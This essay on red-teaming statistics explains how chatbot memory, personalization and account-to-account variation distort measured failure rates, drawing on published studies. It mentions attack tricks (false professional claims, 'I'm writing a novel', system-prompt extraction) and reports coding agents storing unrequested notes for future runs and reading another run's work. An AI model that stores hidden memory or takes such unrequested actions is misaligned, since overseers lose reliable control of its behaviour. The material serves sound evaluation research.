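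The profile increased sycophancy by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT 4.1 Mini. The full history increased it by only 12, 2 and 4 points in the same models. In Llama 4 Scout, the full history increased sycophancy by 25 points and the profile had no significant effect. The Llama result is less certain because the researchers had to exclude 38% of the histories after the model responded to them with gibberish. Neither the profile nor the full history significantly changed sycophancy in GPT 5.1.

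Jain and colleagues also tried conversations that contained nothing about the student. These raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of any difference between memory on and memory off may therefore come from the extra text, regardless of content. The researchers clustered standard errors by student, which corresponds to clustering by account in red-teaming.

In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe quotes Ashia Wilson, one of the study's senior authors, as saying she "would wager this phenomenon would extend well beyond sycophancy". Experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Yildirim suggest she is right, at least for harmful requests.

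Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, came closer to reproducing carry-over because their experiment generated memories from conversations. One language model played a user with a mistaken belief and another played the assistant. A commercial memory system then extracted notes from their conversation, and a model received these notes with a question to which the belief suggested a wrong answer. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to that wrong answer.

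On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when given the whole earlier conversation and 41.2% of the time when given only the notes from Mem0, one of three memory systems in the study. These notes averaged 47 tokens, or roughly two sentences. On science and medicine questions, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7% across the three systems.

The notes seem to have more influence partly because they leave out the assistant's side of the conversation. With Mem0, the model switched about as often when the assistant had criticised the belief (42.1%) as when it had supported it (43.7%). The rate fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake. Formatting the same memories as ordinary chat history also lowered the average rate on moral questions, from 31.2% to 20.0%.

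In red-teaming, memory saved from one test could affect the result of the next. Suppose a tester claims to be a pharmacist, the model doubts the claim and refuses, and the tester starts a new session. A system like Mem0 might save the claim but not the refusal, so the user would already appear to be a pharmacist in the next test. The tester would regard the first test as a clean refusal, although it had changed how likely the model was to refuse in the second.

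Memory can also correct a model. When the user's belief was right, Mem0's notes led the model to the right answer on about 87% of the moral questions it had previously got wrong. Whether memory makes answers more or less accurate depends on what the system saved.

### What ChatGPT stored about a red-teamer

The best evidence that testing leaves traces in an account comes from one person's records. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to print the parts of its system prompt that described him, and published them in *How ChatGPT Remembers You* on his blog, Embrace The Red.

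According to the profile, he "frequently tested AI-model vulnerabilities", had expertise in red-teaming, and had repeatedly asked ChatGPT to remember invented facts to see whether it would recall them later. Some entries, such as those about his book and conference talks, probably came from things he had told ChatGPT. But the entries about vulnerabilities and invented facts describe the tests themselves. In a second account, which he had hardly used until a few weeks earlier, the section about the user contained only "Nothing yet."

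The system prompt also listed about 40 recent conversations, including every message Rehberger had typed but none of ChatGPT's replies. If a red-teamer had run each test in a new session on that version, the model's input for test 41 could already have contained the text of the previous 40 attacks.

Rehberger warns that some details may be invented, since he got them from ChatGPT, which once reported three "memory-wipe events" that never happened. He checked the general structure in both accounts and thinks his description is close to the truth. OpenAI has since changed how memory works, so a profile today may look different.

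He also points out that one user may be unable to reproduce another's results because their histories differ. The software developer Simon Willison had to restart an experiment after he realised that ChatGPT knew his location from earlier chats.

Stored memory may lead a model to treat an account used for red-teaming as a red-teamer's. The model might help more, because a security professional has a legitimate reason to ask about attacks. This would be intent legitimation based on a true fact. The model might instead become more guarded, or behave unusually well because it recognises a test. Rehberger did not compare refusal rates between his two ChatGPT accounts, so his post doesn't show which of these happens, if any.

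In 2026 OpenAI announced "safety summaries", which deliberately carry information between conversations as short notes about earlier context that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A request can look harmless without the context of what the user said the week before. NeuronFeed reports that in OpenAI's internal evaluations of GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm.

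Using earlier chats to make a model more careful is good for users but awkward for testers. A tester who runs twenty sessions about planning an attack on a neighbour may find the model more careful in the twenty-first. The failure rate she measures would then understate the rate for a new user who asks the same thing once. Turning memory off might not help, since that setting doesn't cover OpenAI's use of earlier chats for safety.

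### From inserted memories to accumulated ones

Nearly all of these experiments compare a model with certain memories to one without them. They show that two accounts can have different failure rates because they store different things, which is a reason to expect ρ above zero. The memories did not come from earlier tests, so the experiments don't show that test 1 changes test 2.

PersistBench supplied memories that a language model had written, and Yildirim typed the biography into the prompt. Guo et al. and Bensal et al. used software to extract memories from artificial conversations. Jain et al. used real conversations about coursework, recipes and travel. None of these studies started with a series of attacks or ran tests in a logged-in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini account.

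Attack sessions may leave less in memory than ordinary ones, since Anthropic and Google try to keep prohibited content out of it. They may also leave something more influential, such as a profile like Rehberger's. The experiments with inserted memories can't show what attack sessions leave in memory, because they skip the step where the system selects what to save.

They also show little about how an effect develops over many tests. Bensal and colleagues used one earlier conversation per question and kept each in a separate memory store, so memories could not interfere with one another. In an account with 240 tests, the effect could level off after the first ten, once the system has a settled picture of the user. The tester could then discard those ten and measure a fairly stable failure rate. If the effect grew with every session, there would be no stable rate to measure. The effect could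 also fade as newer memories displaced older ones, in which case tests run close together would have more similar results than tests run far apart.

To test whether stored memory changes later results, a tester would need to run the same list of prompts on several new accounts with memory on, in a different random order for each account. If a prompt fails more often late in the sequence than early, and this doesn't happen in matching accounts where nothing carries over between tests, the earlier tests are affecting the later results. A tester with a single account can't do this properly, because they can run each prompt for the first time only once, and a model update halfway through could have the same effect on results as accumulating memory.

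## How much results differ between accounts

The tester with 240 tests also needs to know how much her account's failure rate might differ from those of other accounts. This depends on ρ, the share of the variance that lies between accounts, which she can't estimate from one account. No published study appears to have measured ρ for safety failures in accounts with memory on. A few studies have compared results across accounts, or across the kinds of history accounts build up, and their figures allow rough estimates of ρ.

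### The same prompts in 800 users' accounts

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) is the largest comparison of real accounts. The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts. Nine prompts each asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies. Two were questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and two asked whether an everyday action was ethically acceptable. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API.

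The users' accounts gave more varied recommendations than the API on all nine prompts. When the prompt asked for companies the user might like, the API named Tesla in 93% of answers, compared with 35% for the users' accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%.

Each user asked each question only once, so there is no way to tell whether the drop from 93% to 35% reflects differences between accounts. About 35% of the answers would name Tesla if every account had a 35% chance of naming it (ρ = 0), or if 35% of accounts always named it and the rest never did (ρ = 1).

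The drop also partly reflects differences between the product and the API that are unrelated to the user. For example, the web version adds the provider's standing instructions even for first-time users.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo tested the effect of personal context on its own by adding it to API calls in one of three forms: a random conversation from WildChat (a public collection of real chatbot conversations), a WildChat conversation on a subject close to the question, or a short invented profile. The profiles tended to produce the most variety, more than the real accounts did. Personal context alone can therefore produce as much variety as real accounts, but the profiles, one of which described a mayor working to improve public health in a village, may have been more colourful than most people's stored memories.

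The 800 accounts were not quite a natural sample either. The survey told ChatGPT users to make sure memory was on and invited them to fill in custom instructions. Half of the 1,606 people who started the survey dropped out, some because they didn't want to create or log into an account. Users were supposed to start a new chat for each question, but the researchers checked 32 shared chats and found earlier conversation in four of them.

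Recommendations are matters of taste, but accounts may also differ on questions with a right answer. Wang, Ho and Koyejo tested this only with simulated users. They gave 514 MMLU questions to ten simulated users, whose scores varied more than those of ten plain API runs. The spread was comparable to the gap of 3.7 percentage points between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard at the time. With Gemini, every simulated user scored lower than every plain run.

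A range of 3.7 points among ten users corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. For a model that gets between 60% and 80% of the questions right, this would put ρ below 0.001, and part of the spread is sampling noise. But answers to individual questions changed more than the average score did. For 23% of the questions, adding a stranger's conversation led GPT-4o mini to give at least one answer that none of its ten plain runs had given. A red-teamer testing one dangerous prompt could therefore find larger differences between accounts than one who averages over hundreds of prompts.

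### The product with personalization off

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Jennifer Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the product alone can change results. (Angelina Wang led the separate study of 800 users.) The researchers compared the web versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the corresponding APIs, testing seven systems on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026.

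The team used five new accounts for ChatGPT, three for Claude and three for Gemini. All accounts with the same provider had the same plan and visible settings. They turned off memory, chat history and other personalization. They also disabled web search, except in Gemini, where they told the model not to use it. They ran every question five times, rotated the runs across accounts, and sent each question to the API and the web version within seconds of each other.

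The API still scored 3.4 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.6 points. It was also more consistent. Two runs on the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time through the web version.

The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, which is closer to what red-teamers measure than a knowledge quiz. Each item pairs a Reddit post about a personal conflict with a version that reverses who is in the wrong, and a model fails if it tells both posters they are in the right. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on about 27% of the pairs through the API and 56% through the web version. GPT 5.3 Instant failed slightly less often through the web version.

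Adding approximate copies of the providers' standing instructions to the API calls made the API about as inconsistent as the web version but didn't close the gap in scores. Wang, Baumann and colleagues could not confirm that the web version and the API ran exactly the same model, so some of the gap may come from a difference between models.

A blank account with personalization off already differs from the API, so personalization can't explain the whole gap between the API and real users in the 800-user study. There is no standard correction, because the direction of the difference varies. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how readily chatbots validate a pseudoscientific claim, scored GPT-4.1 at 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 15.0 through the API to 35.7 on the web.

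### Three accounts per provider

Wang, Baumann and colleagues also checked whether the accounts differed from one another. They ran 200 questions from BBQ, a test of whether models rely on stereotypes about social groups, three times in each of three accounts. The accounts were on the same plan, and the team ran them at roughly the same times. The scores were:

| System | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 | Standard deviation | Published p-value |
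|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT 5.3 Instant) | 93.9% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 1.83 points | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.8% | 0.59 points | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8% | 84.1% | 83.5% | 0.28 points | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 91.5% | 91.2% | 91.8% | 0.26 points | 0.96 |

The paper reports no large or statistically significant differences between accounts. This seems right for Claude and Gemini, although the paper doesn't explain why Sonnet scored about 84% in this check but 93.1% on the same benchmark in the main experiment.

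The test behind these p-values treats the roughly 600 answers from each account as independent, although they are three answers to each of 200 questions. Like the usual interval in the study by Zhou and colleagues, it therefore wrongly counts fixed differences in question difficulty as noise, even though every account answered the same questions.

The p-values for Claude and Gemini are a warning sign because the accounts agreed more closely than independent samples of 600 answers should. If the accounts were identical and the test assumed the right amount of noise, each p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Three values of 0.92 or more would then occur only about once in 2,000 times.

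### A recalculation of the ChatGPT check

This recalculation uses the paper's figures but does not appear in the paper. In the main experiment, two runs of GPT 5.3 Instant on the same BBQ question through the web version agreed 94.5% of the time and so disagreed 5.5% of the time. If the model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single answer. The average variance within a question is therefore 0.055 / 2 = 0.0275. The published test in effect uses a variance of 0.928 × 0.072 ≈ 0.067, which is 2.4 times as large.

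The test statistic is the sum of the squared differences between each account's score and the average of the three, divided by the noise variance of one account's score. In squared percentage points, the two versions are:

all variation counted as noise: (1.1² + 2.1² + 1.0²) / 1.11 ≈ 6

only variation within questions: (1.1² + 2.1² + 1.0²) / 0.46 ≈ 14

With three accounts, the statistic has 2 degrees of freedom. A value of 6 gives a p-value of about 0.05 (the paper prints 0.08, although its rounded percentages give a lower number). A value of 14 gives about 0.001, which stays below 0.01 after correcting for the four systems the team tested. The other three systems are not significant after the same correction, with p-values of about 0.2 for Haiku, 0.4 for Sonnet and 0.6 for Gemini.

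So the second ChatGPT account probably scored lower for some reason other than chance in individual answers. With that noise subtracted, the standard deviation between accounts is about 1.7 points, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.004. Even a ρ this small matters with 600 answers per account, because the design effect is 1 + 599 × 0.004, or about 3.4. The 600 answers then give about as much information about ChatGPT accounts in general as 180 independent answers would.

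For the tester with 240 tests and a 25% failure rate, a ρ of 0.004 would raise the standard error from 2.8 points to 3.9, far below the 10 points she gets with a ρ of 0.05. But three accounts are too few to rule out a much larger ρ. If account scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for ρ runs from below 0.001 to about 0.2, and a ρ of 0.2 would give her a standard error of about 19 points.

The recalculation also covers only one benchmark, and nobody planned it before seeing the data. It assumes that answers within a run don't affect each other, but the paper is inconsistent about how the questions were asked. According to the main text, every question went into a fresh chat, but according to an appendix, later BBQ questions were sent with the conversation history of earlier ones. If the appendix is right, the proper unit of analysis might be a whole run, and each account had only three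 runs. A separate test with single-question chats gave nearly the same average score for ChatGPT (93.7% against 93.9%), but similar averages don't show that the answers were independent.

### Whole runs that rose or fell together

The main experiment allows another check that is also not in the paper. For each system and benchmark, Wang, Baumann and colleagues report the standard error of the gap between API and web scores over the five runs. If the runs differed only because of chance in individual answers, the agreement rates would predict the size of this error.

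For GPT 5.3 Instant on BBQ, the predicted error was 0.7 points and the actual error was 0.5. The five runs came from more than one account, so this result does not support the idea that ChatGPT accounts differ on BBQ. It weakens the case from the three-account check, though five runs are too few to rule out a difference of one or two points.

But on WinoGrande, a test of working out which noun a sentence refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking averaged 94.0% through the API and 75.0% through the web version. The predicted standard error of this gap is about 1.4 points, but the actual one was 4.9, which means the gap's standard deviation between runs was about 11 points. GPT 5.3 Instant's runs on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also varied more than twice as much as predicted.

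Something shared by all the answers in a run must have raised or lowered their scores together. It could have been the browser session, a hidden choice of model, or the account, since the team rotated runs across accounts. An update between days is unlikely to explain the WinoGrande result, because the team collected all of those runs on the same day. These accounts had memory off, so a red-teamer who turns off memory and runs all her tests in one sitting could still get a failure rate that another account or session would not reproduce.

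### Time of day and day of the week

Tests from one account may give similar results partly because of when they ran. Providers might save computing power when many people are online, for example by sending requests to a smaller version of the model. A tester who always works on weekday afternoons would then measure only the version served at those times.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for regular cycles in GPT-4o's performance. They sent a fixed version of the model the same physics question through the API ten times every three hours for almost three months and got 6,930 answers, which scored an average of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then split the series of three-hourly averages into cycles of different lengths. Six cycles stood out, with lengths from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days, and together they accounted for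 20.3% of the variance in the averages. The combined pattern moved the expected score by up to 0.14.

This would be a serious problem for anyone who tests at only one time of day, but the evidence for it is weak. The study tested about 87 cycle lengths, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so about four should stand out by chance, and finding six is not surprising. There was no peak at exactly 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this by a daily rhythm that changes over the week, which would produce peaks on either side of 24 hours.

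The total variation also suggests that any real cycles are small. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten should have a variance of 0.26² / 10, or about 0.0068, even if time has no effect. The reported strengths of the six cycles imply that the actual variance was about 0.0069. Random variation among the answers in each average therefore explains almost all of the variance, and time of day can explain little of it. A method that picks the strongest cycles in a noisy series will always appear to explain some of the variance.

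Wang, Baumann and colleagues found no sign of such cycles in their comparison of web and API answers. Using about 50,000 answers with recorded times, they tested whether the hour or the weekday helped predict whether an answer was correct, after accounting for the question and for whether it went through the API or the web. The hour explained at most 0.11% of the variance, an amount that fitting 24 separate hourly averages could easily explain by chance. The weekday explained at most 0.04%, but that test is less convincing because the team often collected all the data for a benchmark within a few days.

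*Agents of Discovery* (2025) reported a similar result from a smaller test, which ran the same task with GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend. The API responded faster at the weekend, but the average results stayed fairly stable.

Changes to the product over months can matter far more. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, a version of xAI's Grok 4.1 scored similarly for validating the pseudoscientific claim through the API (74.8) and on the web (71.7) in November 2025. Three months later, the API version still scored 75, but the web version scored almost zero.

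### Accounts with different histories

The three-account check compared blank accounts. Accounts with memory should differ more from each other, and the size of the differences could depend on how long people have used the accounts.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, studied AI office assistants that handled a long series of harmless tasks. In an invented medical practice, for example, the assistant might store one patient's details and later reveal them in a reply to another. After every 200 tasks, the researchers tested the assistant with the same 40 prompts, using a read-only copy of the memory so that the tests did not change it. They counted a failure only if the same model answered safely without memory and the unsafe content could have come from the stored material.

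Failures mostly became more common as memory grew. In the two invented workplaces, the failure rate reached about 30% to 50% with memory systems that searched widely across the whole history. With a system that kept only recent material, the rate stayed flat, often between 10% and 20%. Most of the rise remained when the researchers shuffled the order of the tasks, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order. Al-Tawaha and colleagues warn that their harder prompts came from cases that had already caused failures in a pilot, so the rates don't describe normal use.

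They found a similar rise in coding agents whose memory filled with routine notes unrelated to the test. Results again differed between platforms. With the longest memory, GPT-5.4 exposed passwords or other credentials in 10% of tests on one platform and 30% on another.

If commercial chatbots behave similarly, a new account and a three-year-old one could have quite different failure rates. If age alone split accounts into the 10% and 40% groups of the earlier example, ρ would be 0.12, 30 times the estimate from the blank ChatGPT accounts. But the study varied memory length within a few fixed histories, so it doesn't show how much accounts of the same age differ.

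*Retrieved but Not Delivered* (2026) gives a rough figure for this variation. It tested an agent that has to remember images, using several random seeds that each produced a different chain of tasks. With 43 questions per seed, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was 8.0 points, and sampling noise could explain 6.1 points. In a longer version with 4,870 questions per seed, the standard deviation was still 3.2 points, though noise could explain only 0.6.

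The figures for all four versions of the test imply a ρ between about 0.005 and 0.02. The paper treats the variation left after subtracting noise as an upper limit on how much the chains differ in difficulty, because questions within a chain may depend on each other. If a ρ of 0.02 also applied to unsafe answers, the tester's 240 tests would count as about 42 independent ones. Remembering images is very different from refusing a dangerous request, though, so this is only a guide to how much differences in history can affect results.

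Existing safety studies don't show how much results differ between accounts. PersistBench pairs each set of memories with its own question, so it can't separate the effect of the user from the effect of the prompt. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) graded how ChatGPT responds to a simulated user in difficult personal conversations, including whether it reinforces delusions. It used the ChatGPT web product, but with new accounts that had no history of ordinary use.

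The study of student conversations by Jain and colleagues came closest to the necessary design. They collected three answers to each conflict with each student's history, or up to 1,140 answers per model for each type of context. These repeated answers could be used to estimate how much of the variation in sycophancy lies between people, but Jain and colleagues focused on the average change. They found no significant association between the size of the change and a student's gender or political views. A ρ estimated from these data would still apply only to histories inserted through an API, and to sycophancy rather than dangerous answers.

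## What several studies from one account show together

The tester's 240 tests came as six studies of 40, each on a different subject. If all six find failure rates near 25%, the last five in one sense confirm the first, because each collected new data. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, call this "replication" and use "reproducibility" for analysing the original data again.

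A replication is useful mainly because it changes parts of the original study. Vaugrante and colleagues retested five published prompting techniques with their own choice of tasks and models. One was adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. The original study had reported an average improvement of about 36% over 17 models and 12 benchmarks, while Vaugrante and colleagues found an average of 0% over six models. Repeating the original tasks on the original models might never have shown this difference. Similarly, six studies run in one account can't show what would happen in another account.

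### Two published cases that come close

No published red-teaming report clearly presents several studies from one account as confirming one another. The nearest is Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test four chatbots on 13 mental health conditions and concluded that the chatbots missed warning signs across all the conditions. According to the methodology, the testers used teen accounts where the provider offered them, but it does not include how many accounts they used or how they handled memory.

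The published excerpts contain two clues that tests may have shared an account, though neither proves it. Gemini calls the tester "Lakeesha" in separate conversations about symptoms of psychosis and about mania. ChatGPT, answering what the report labels a single, explicit prompt about self-harm, offers to look for support in Contra Costa County "since you mentioned living there before". But the testers may have given several accounts the same name, and ChatGPT may have misstated where it got the location.

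If the tests did share accounts, the name and the county point to different problems. The name was probably in the account from the start, which would make it common background. The county would have come from an earlier conversation, which would be carry-over if it affected how safe the answer was. Common Sense Media uses this answer to show that ChatGPT does better on single prompts than in long conversations, but a prompt that arrives with details from an earlier chat is not a clean example of a single prompt. The harmful answers in the report are still harmful, whichever accounts they came from.

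The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) has a different weakness. Its researchers opened three ChatGPT accounts as invented 13-year-olds and used each one to test a single subject: self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, or substance abuse. Any difference in results between subjects could therefore be due to differences between the accounts.

The Center then sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times and judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful. These responses can't share an account's memory, but they come from only 60 prompts. If ρ within a prompt were 0.5, the standard error would be about 4.7 points instead of 1.4. The responses also can't show whether the three accounts were typical of teenagers' accounts, because the API calls didn't go through one.

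Since neither report is a verified case, the constructed example has to serve for the arithmetic.

### Why more studies don't remove the account term

With several studies, the model for a single test needs one more term:

result = overall rate + account term + study term + residual

The study term is the amount by which one study's subject and prompts raise or lower the failure rate. For *k* studies of *m* tests each, all in one account, the variance of the average failure rate is

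account variance + study variance/k + residual variance/(km)

Averaging the six studies partly cancels out the study terms and the residuals, but not the account term, which is the same in every study. If tests on this account fail 10 percentage points more often than average, all six failure rates are about 10 points too high, and so is their mean.

In a hypothetical example, the standard deviation is 9.7 points between accounts, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.05, and 6 points between studies. With six studies of 40 tests each, the account, the studies and the individual tests contribute about 94, 6 and 7 squared points to the variance. The standard error is √107, or about 10.3 points.

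| Design, with 40 tests per study | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Six studies in one account, ignoring the account term | 3.6 points |
| Six studies in one account | 10.3 points |
| Twelve studies in one account | 10.0 points |
| Unlimited studies in one account | 9.7 points |
| Six studies in six accounts | 5.4 points |

The tester gains 0.3 points by doubling her work in the same account, but she would have gained almost 5 by running the original six studies in six randomly chosen accounts.

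Two tests from different studies in this account have a correlation of only 0.05, but two study averages have a correlation of 0.54, because averaging 40 tests removes most of the residual but leaves the account term unchanged. When the design effect is applied to studies instead of tests, the six studies count as about 1.6 studies from separate accounts, and even an unlimited number from this account would count as fewer than two.

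### How meta-analysts handle dependent studies

Meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from several studies, has methods for studies that share participants or a laboratory. The usual random-effects method, which allows the true result to differ between studies, does not account for this sharing. It estimates uncertainty from how much the study results differ, and a term that all the studies share does not change those differences. For the six studies in one account, it would typically give the standard error of 3.6 points. A 95% interval based on it would contain the average over all accounts only about half the time. If the studies came from six accounts, the same calculation would give about 5.4 points, which is correct.

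A three-level model adds a level for whatever the studies share, here the account, so it matches the variance formula above. Robust variance estimation, which Hedges, Tipton and Johnson introduced into meta-analysis in 2010, is another option and works much like Miller's clustered standard error. Both methods need several groups of related studies, so neither works when all the studies come from one account.

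The simplest method is to average all the results from one account before combining them with other testers' results. A reader who collects reports from ten red teams would then enter this tester's six studies as one result. If she entered them separately, one account could supply six of fifteen results.

### Combined p-values overstate the evidence

Suppose the provider says that such tests fail 15% of the time, averaged over all accounts, and the tester sees 10 failures out of 40 in each of six studies. If the true rate were 15%, about 6.7% of such studies would have 10 or more failures, so no single study is significant at the 5% level. Fisher's method, the best-known way to combine p-values, multiplies them and calculates how often independent studies would give a product that small. The combined p-value for the six studies is 0.0012. For twelve such studies, it would be about 0.00001.

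These figures are good evidence that her account fails more than 15% of the time on these prompts, but poor evidence against the provider's claim. If accounts differ by a standard deviation of 9.7 points, a tester who picks one at random will get a result at least 10 points above the average about one time in six, even if the provider is right. That chance stays almost the same if the tester runs twelve studies on the same account.

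*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes an extreme version of the error, in which researchers run a benchmark repeatedly with the model's randomness switched off, so every run gives the same answers. If they count each run as new evidence, they can make the p-value as small as they like without learning anything new. The tester's later studies do provide new information, but only about one account.

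Morton Brown's 1975 version of Fisher's method handles correlated tests, but it requires the correlations between them. Here those correlations depend on the account variance, so the tester would again have to take a value for that variance from other accounts.

### Agreement between the studies

Study results from one account will usually look more consistent than results from six, even though they come from a narrower base. In this example, their standard deviation is about 8.9 points, compared with 13.2 points for six accounts. This can mislead readers, who often take agreement between studies as a sign that a result will hold elsewhere. Measures of heterogeneity (variation between studies beyond sampling noise) can't detect the narrower base because they also rely on differences between the studies.

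The tester's own choices can also make the studies agree. After study 1, she knows which phrasings worked and may build study 2 around them. Lin warns that language models make it unusually easy to try many prompts and settings, which increases the risk of chance findings. If the tester ran nine studies and wrote up only the six that agreed, their agreement is very weak evidence.

### When an earlier study changes a later one

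So far the account term has been constant, but with memory on, the first study may also affect the result of the fourth. If the tester says she is a nurse in study 1 and the system saves that claim, the model may still treat her as a nurse in study 4, where she asks about overdoses without mentioning a job. Her report would then describe the same failure in two different scenarios, although the failure in study 4 might not have occurred without study 1.

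Carry-over can also reduce failures. In pilot runs for *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025), customised versions of ChatGPT that had identified a type of attack were more likely to refuse similar inputs later in the conversation. The researchers therefore started every attempt in a new chat with memory and custom instructions off. Stored memory might have the same effect across studies run from the same account.

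A log of results by date can help to tell carry-over from common background. Each of these invented logs has 60 failures in 240 tests:

| Cause | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 | Study 5 | Study 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common background only | 10 | 11 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Carry-over that builds up | 4 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| One influential memory saved in study 1 | 3 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
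| Model update before study 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 14 | 15 |

Background common to all the tests in an account leaves the log flat, so a flat log isn't evidence that the account is typical. Carry-over between tests may appear as a slope or a step. A model update can also cause a step, but that step should appear in other accounts at about the same time. The date of a step may not identify the test that caused it. For example, Embrace The Red notes that it is unclear how often ChatGPT updated its stored profile of the user.

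Small changes in the log are also hard to detect. With 120 tests in each half of the series, a difference of less than about 11 points between the halves would not be significant. The order of the studies may coincide with something else, such as a change of subject. If the tester's fourth study was her only one on malware, a jump at study 4 could come from the subject. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports a similar limitation. Its 11 industry practitioners all tried three red-teaming methods in the same order, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the order.

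### What the series does replicate

Six studies on six subjects are real replication across prompts. For a claim about the tester's own account, differences between accounts add no error. The standard error would be 8.9 points for one study of 40 tests, and it is 3.6 for all six together. A single study of 240 tests on one subject would give 6.6, because more tests on malware don't measure how the account handles medical questions. Varying the subject was therefore a good use of her time, provided carry-over is negligible.

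The prompts have to differ in more than wording. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) criticises common sets of attack prompts for their repetitive structure and short, single-turn format. It calculates that 75 successful attacks out of 150 give a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%, but adds that the real uncertainty is probably much larger because real-world prompts may not resemble the benchmark's. Six studies that all open with "I'm writing a novel" may provide little more evidence than one study of that trick.

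A comparison within the account can also replicate well. If the tester randomly assigns two phrasings of each attack in all six studies, and the second phrasing fails more often in every study, she has replicated the effect of phrasing across six topics, but in only one account.

### Re-analysing finished work

The tester can repair much of this after the tests end. She should first restate the claim to specify what she sampled. "The chatbot fails 25% of the time" becomes "in one account with memory on, 60 of 240 tests on six subjects failed between 3 and 21 May."

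She should also state how she pooled the studies and what she left out. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) checked an evaluation of eight language models and found that two equally defensible rules for merging repeated rounds of testing gave different results for four of them. The choice of rule changed the overall figure by 7 percentage points. If two such rules give different results, she should report both results.

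Next she needs the order of the tests, which she may be able to rebuild from the dates in the chat history. Her list should include pilot tests and any private chats in the account, since these could also have left memories. Some studies don't record enough to rebuild the order. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* put 44 questions about vitamin D to each chatbot in new chats, but reports only that the testing took place between May 10 and May 15, 2026, so nobody can now check whether answers changed during that time.

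Once she knows the order of the tests, she can plot failures against it, marking each test's subject and the dates of any known updates. She should also search the answers for details that no prompt in that session supplied, such as the county in ChatGPT's answer to Common Sense Media. Even one such detail shows that outside information reached a test, even if the failure rate looks flat. Finding none doesn't rule this out, because a memory can influence an answer without appearing in it.

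If something leaked between tests, the tester has to ask whether the leak could have produced her result. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) faced this question in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, which compared the coding agents Claude Code and Codex over several runs each. Twice, Claude saved unrequested notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory. Later runs did not receive the notes only because the researchers never reused a folder path. In another case, a Codex run read the unfinished solution of a parallel Claude run.

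Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the contaminated runs, repeated them in isolation and published the discarded logs. In the six runs of an earlier study, Codex had written 19 to 41 memorised answers into its programs and Claude had written none. The researchers could not rule out leaks between those runs, but they argued that copying could not explain the result, because an agent that copied Claude's program would have copied one without memorised answers. A red-teamer can sometimes argue in the same way that if a failure occurred in the first test of a new account, no earlier test could have caused it.

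The next step is to recalculate the standard error for a range of assumed values of ρ, since one account can't reveal the true one. For the six studies, again with a standard deviation of 6 points between studies, the results are:

| Assumed ρ | Standard error, one account | Standard error if the studies had used six accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 points | 3.7 points |
| 0.004 | 4.6 points | 3.9 points |
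| 0.02 | 7.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 0.05 | 10.3 points | 5.4 points |
| 0.2 | 19.7 points | 8.6 points |

The value of 0.004 is the rough estimate from the three blank ChatGPT accounts, and 0.2 is about the upper end of its interval. The tester can also calculate how large ρ can be before her conclusion loses support. For the claim that the average failure rate over all accounts is above 10%, the lower end of her 95% interval stays above 10% as long as ρ is below about 0.024. Readers can then judge whether accounts are likely to be that similar. Such a table is more useful than a warning alone. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through an agent's memory, warns that its intervals treat test episodes as independent but doesn't say how much wider they should be.

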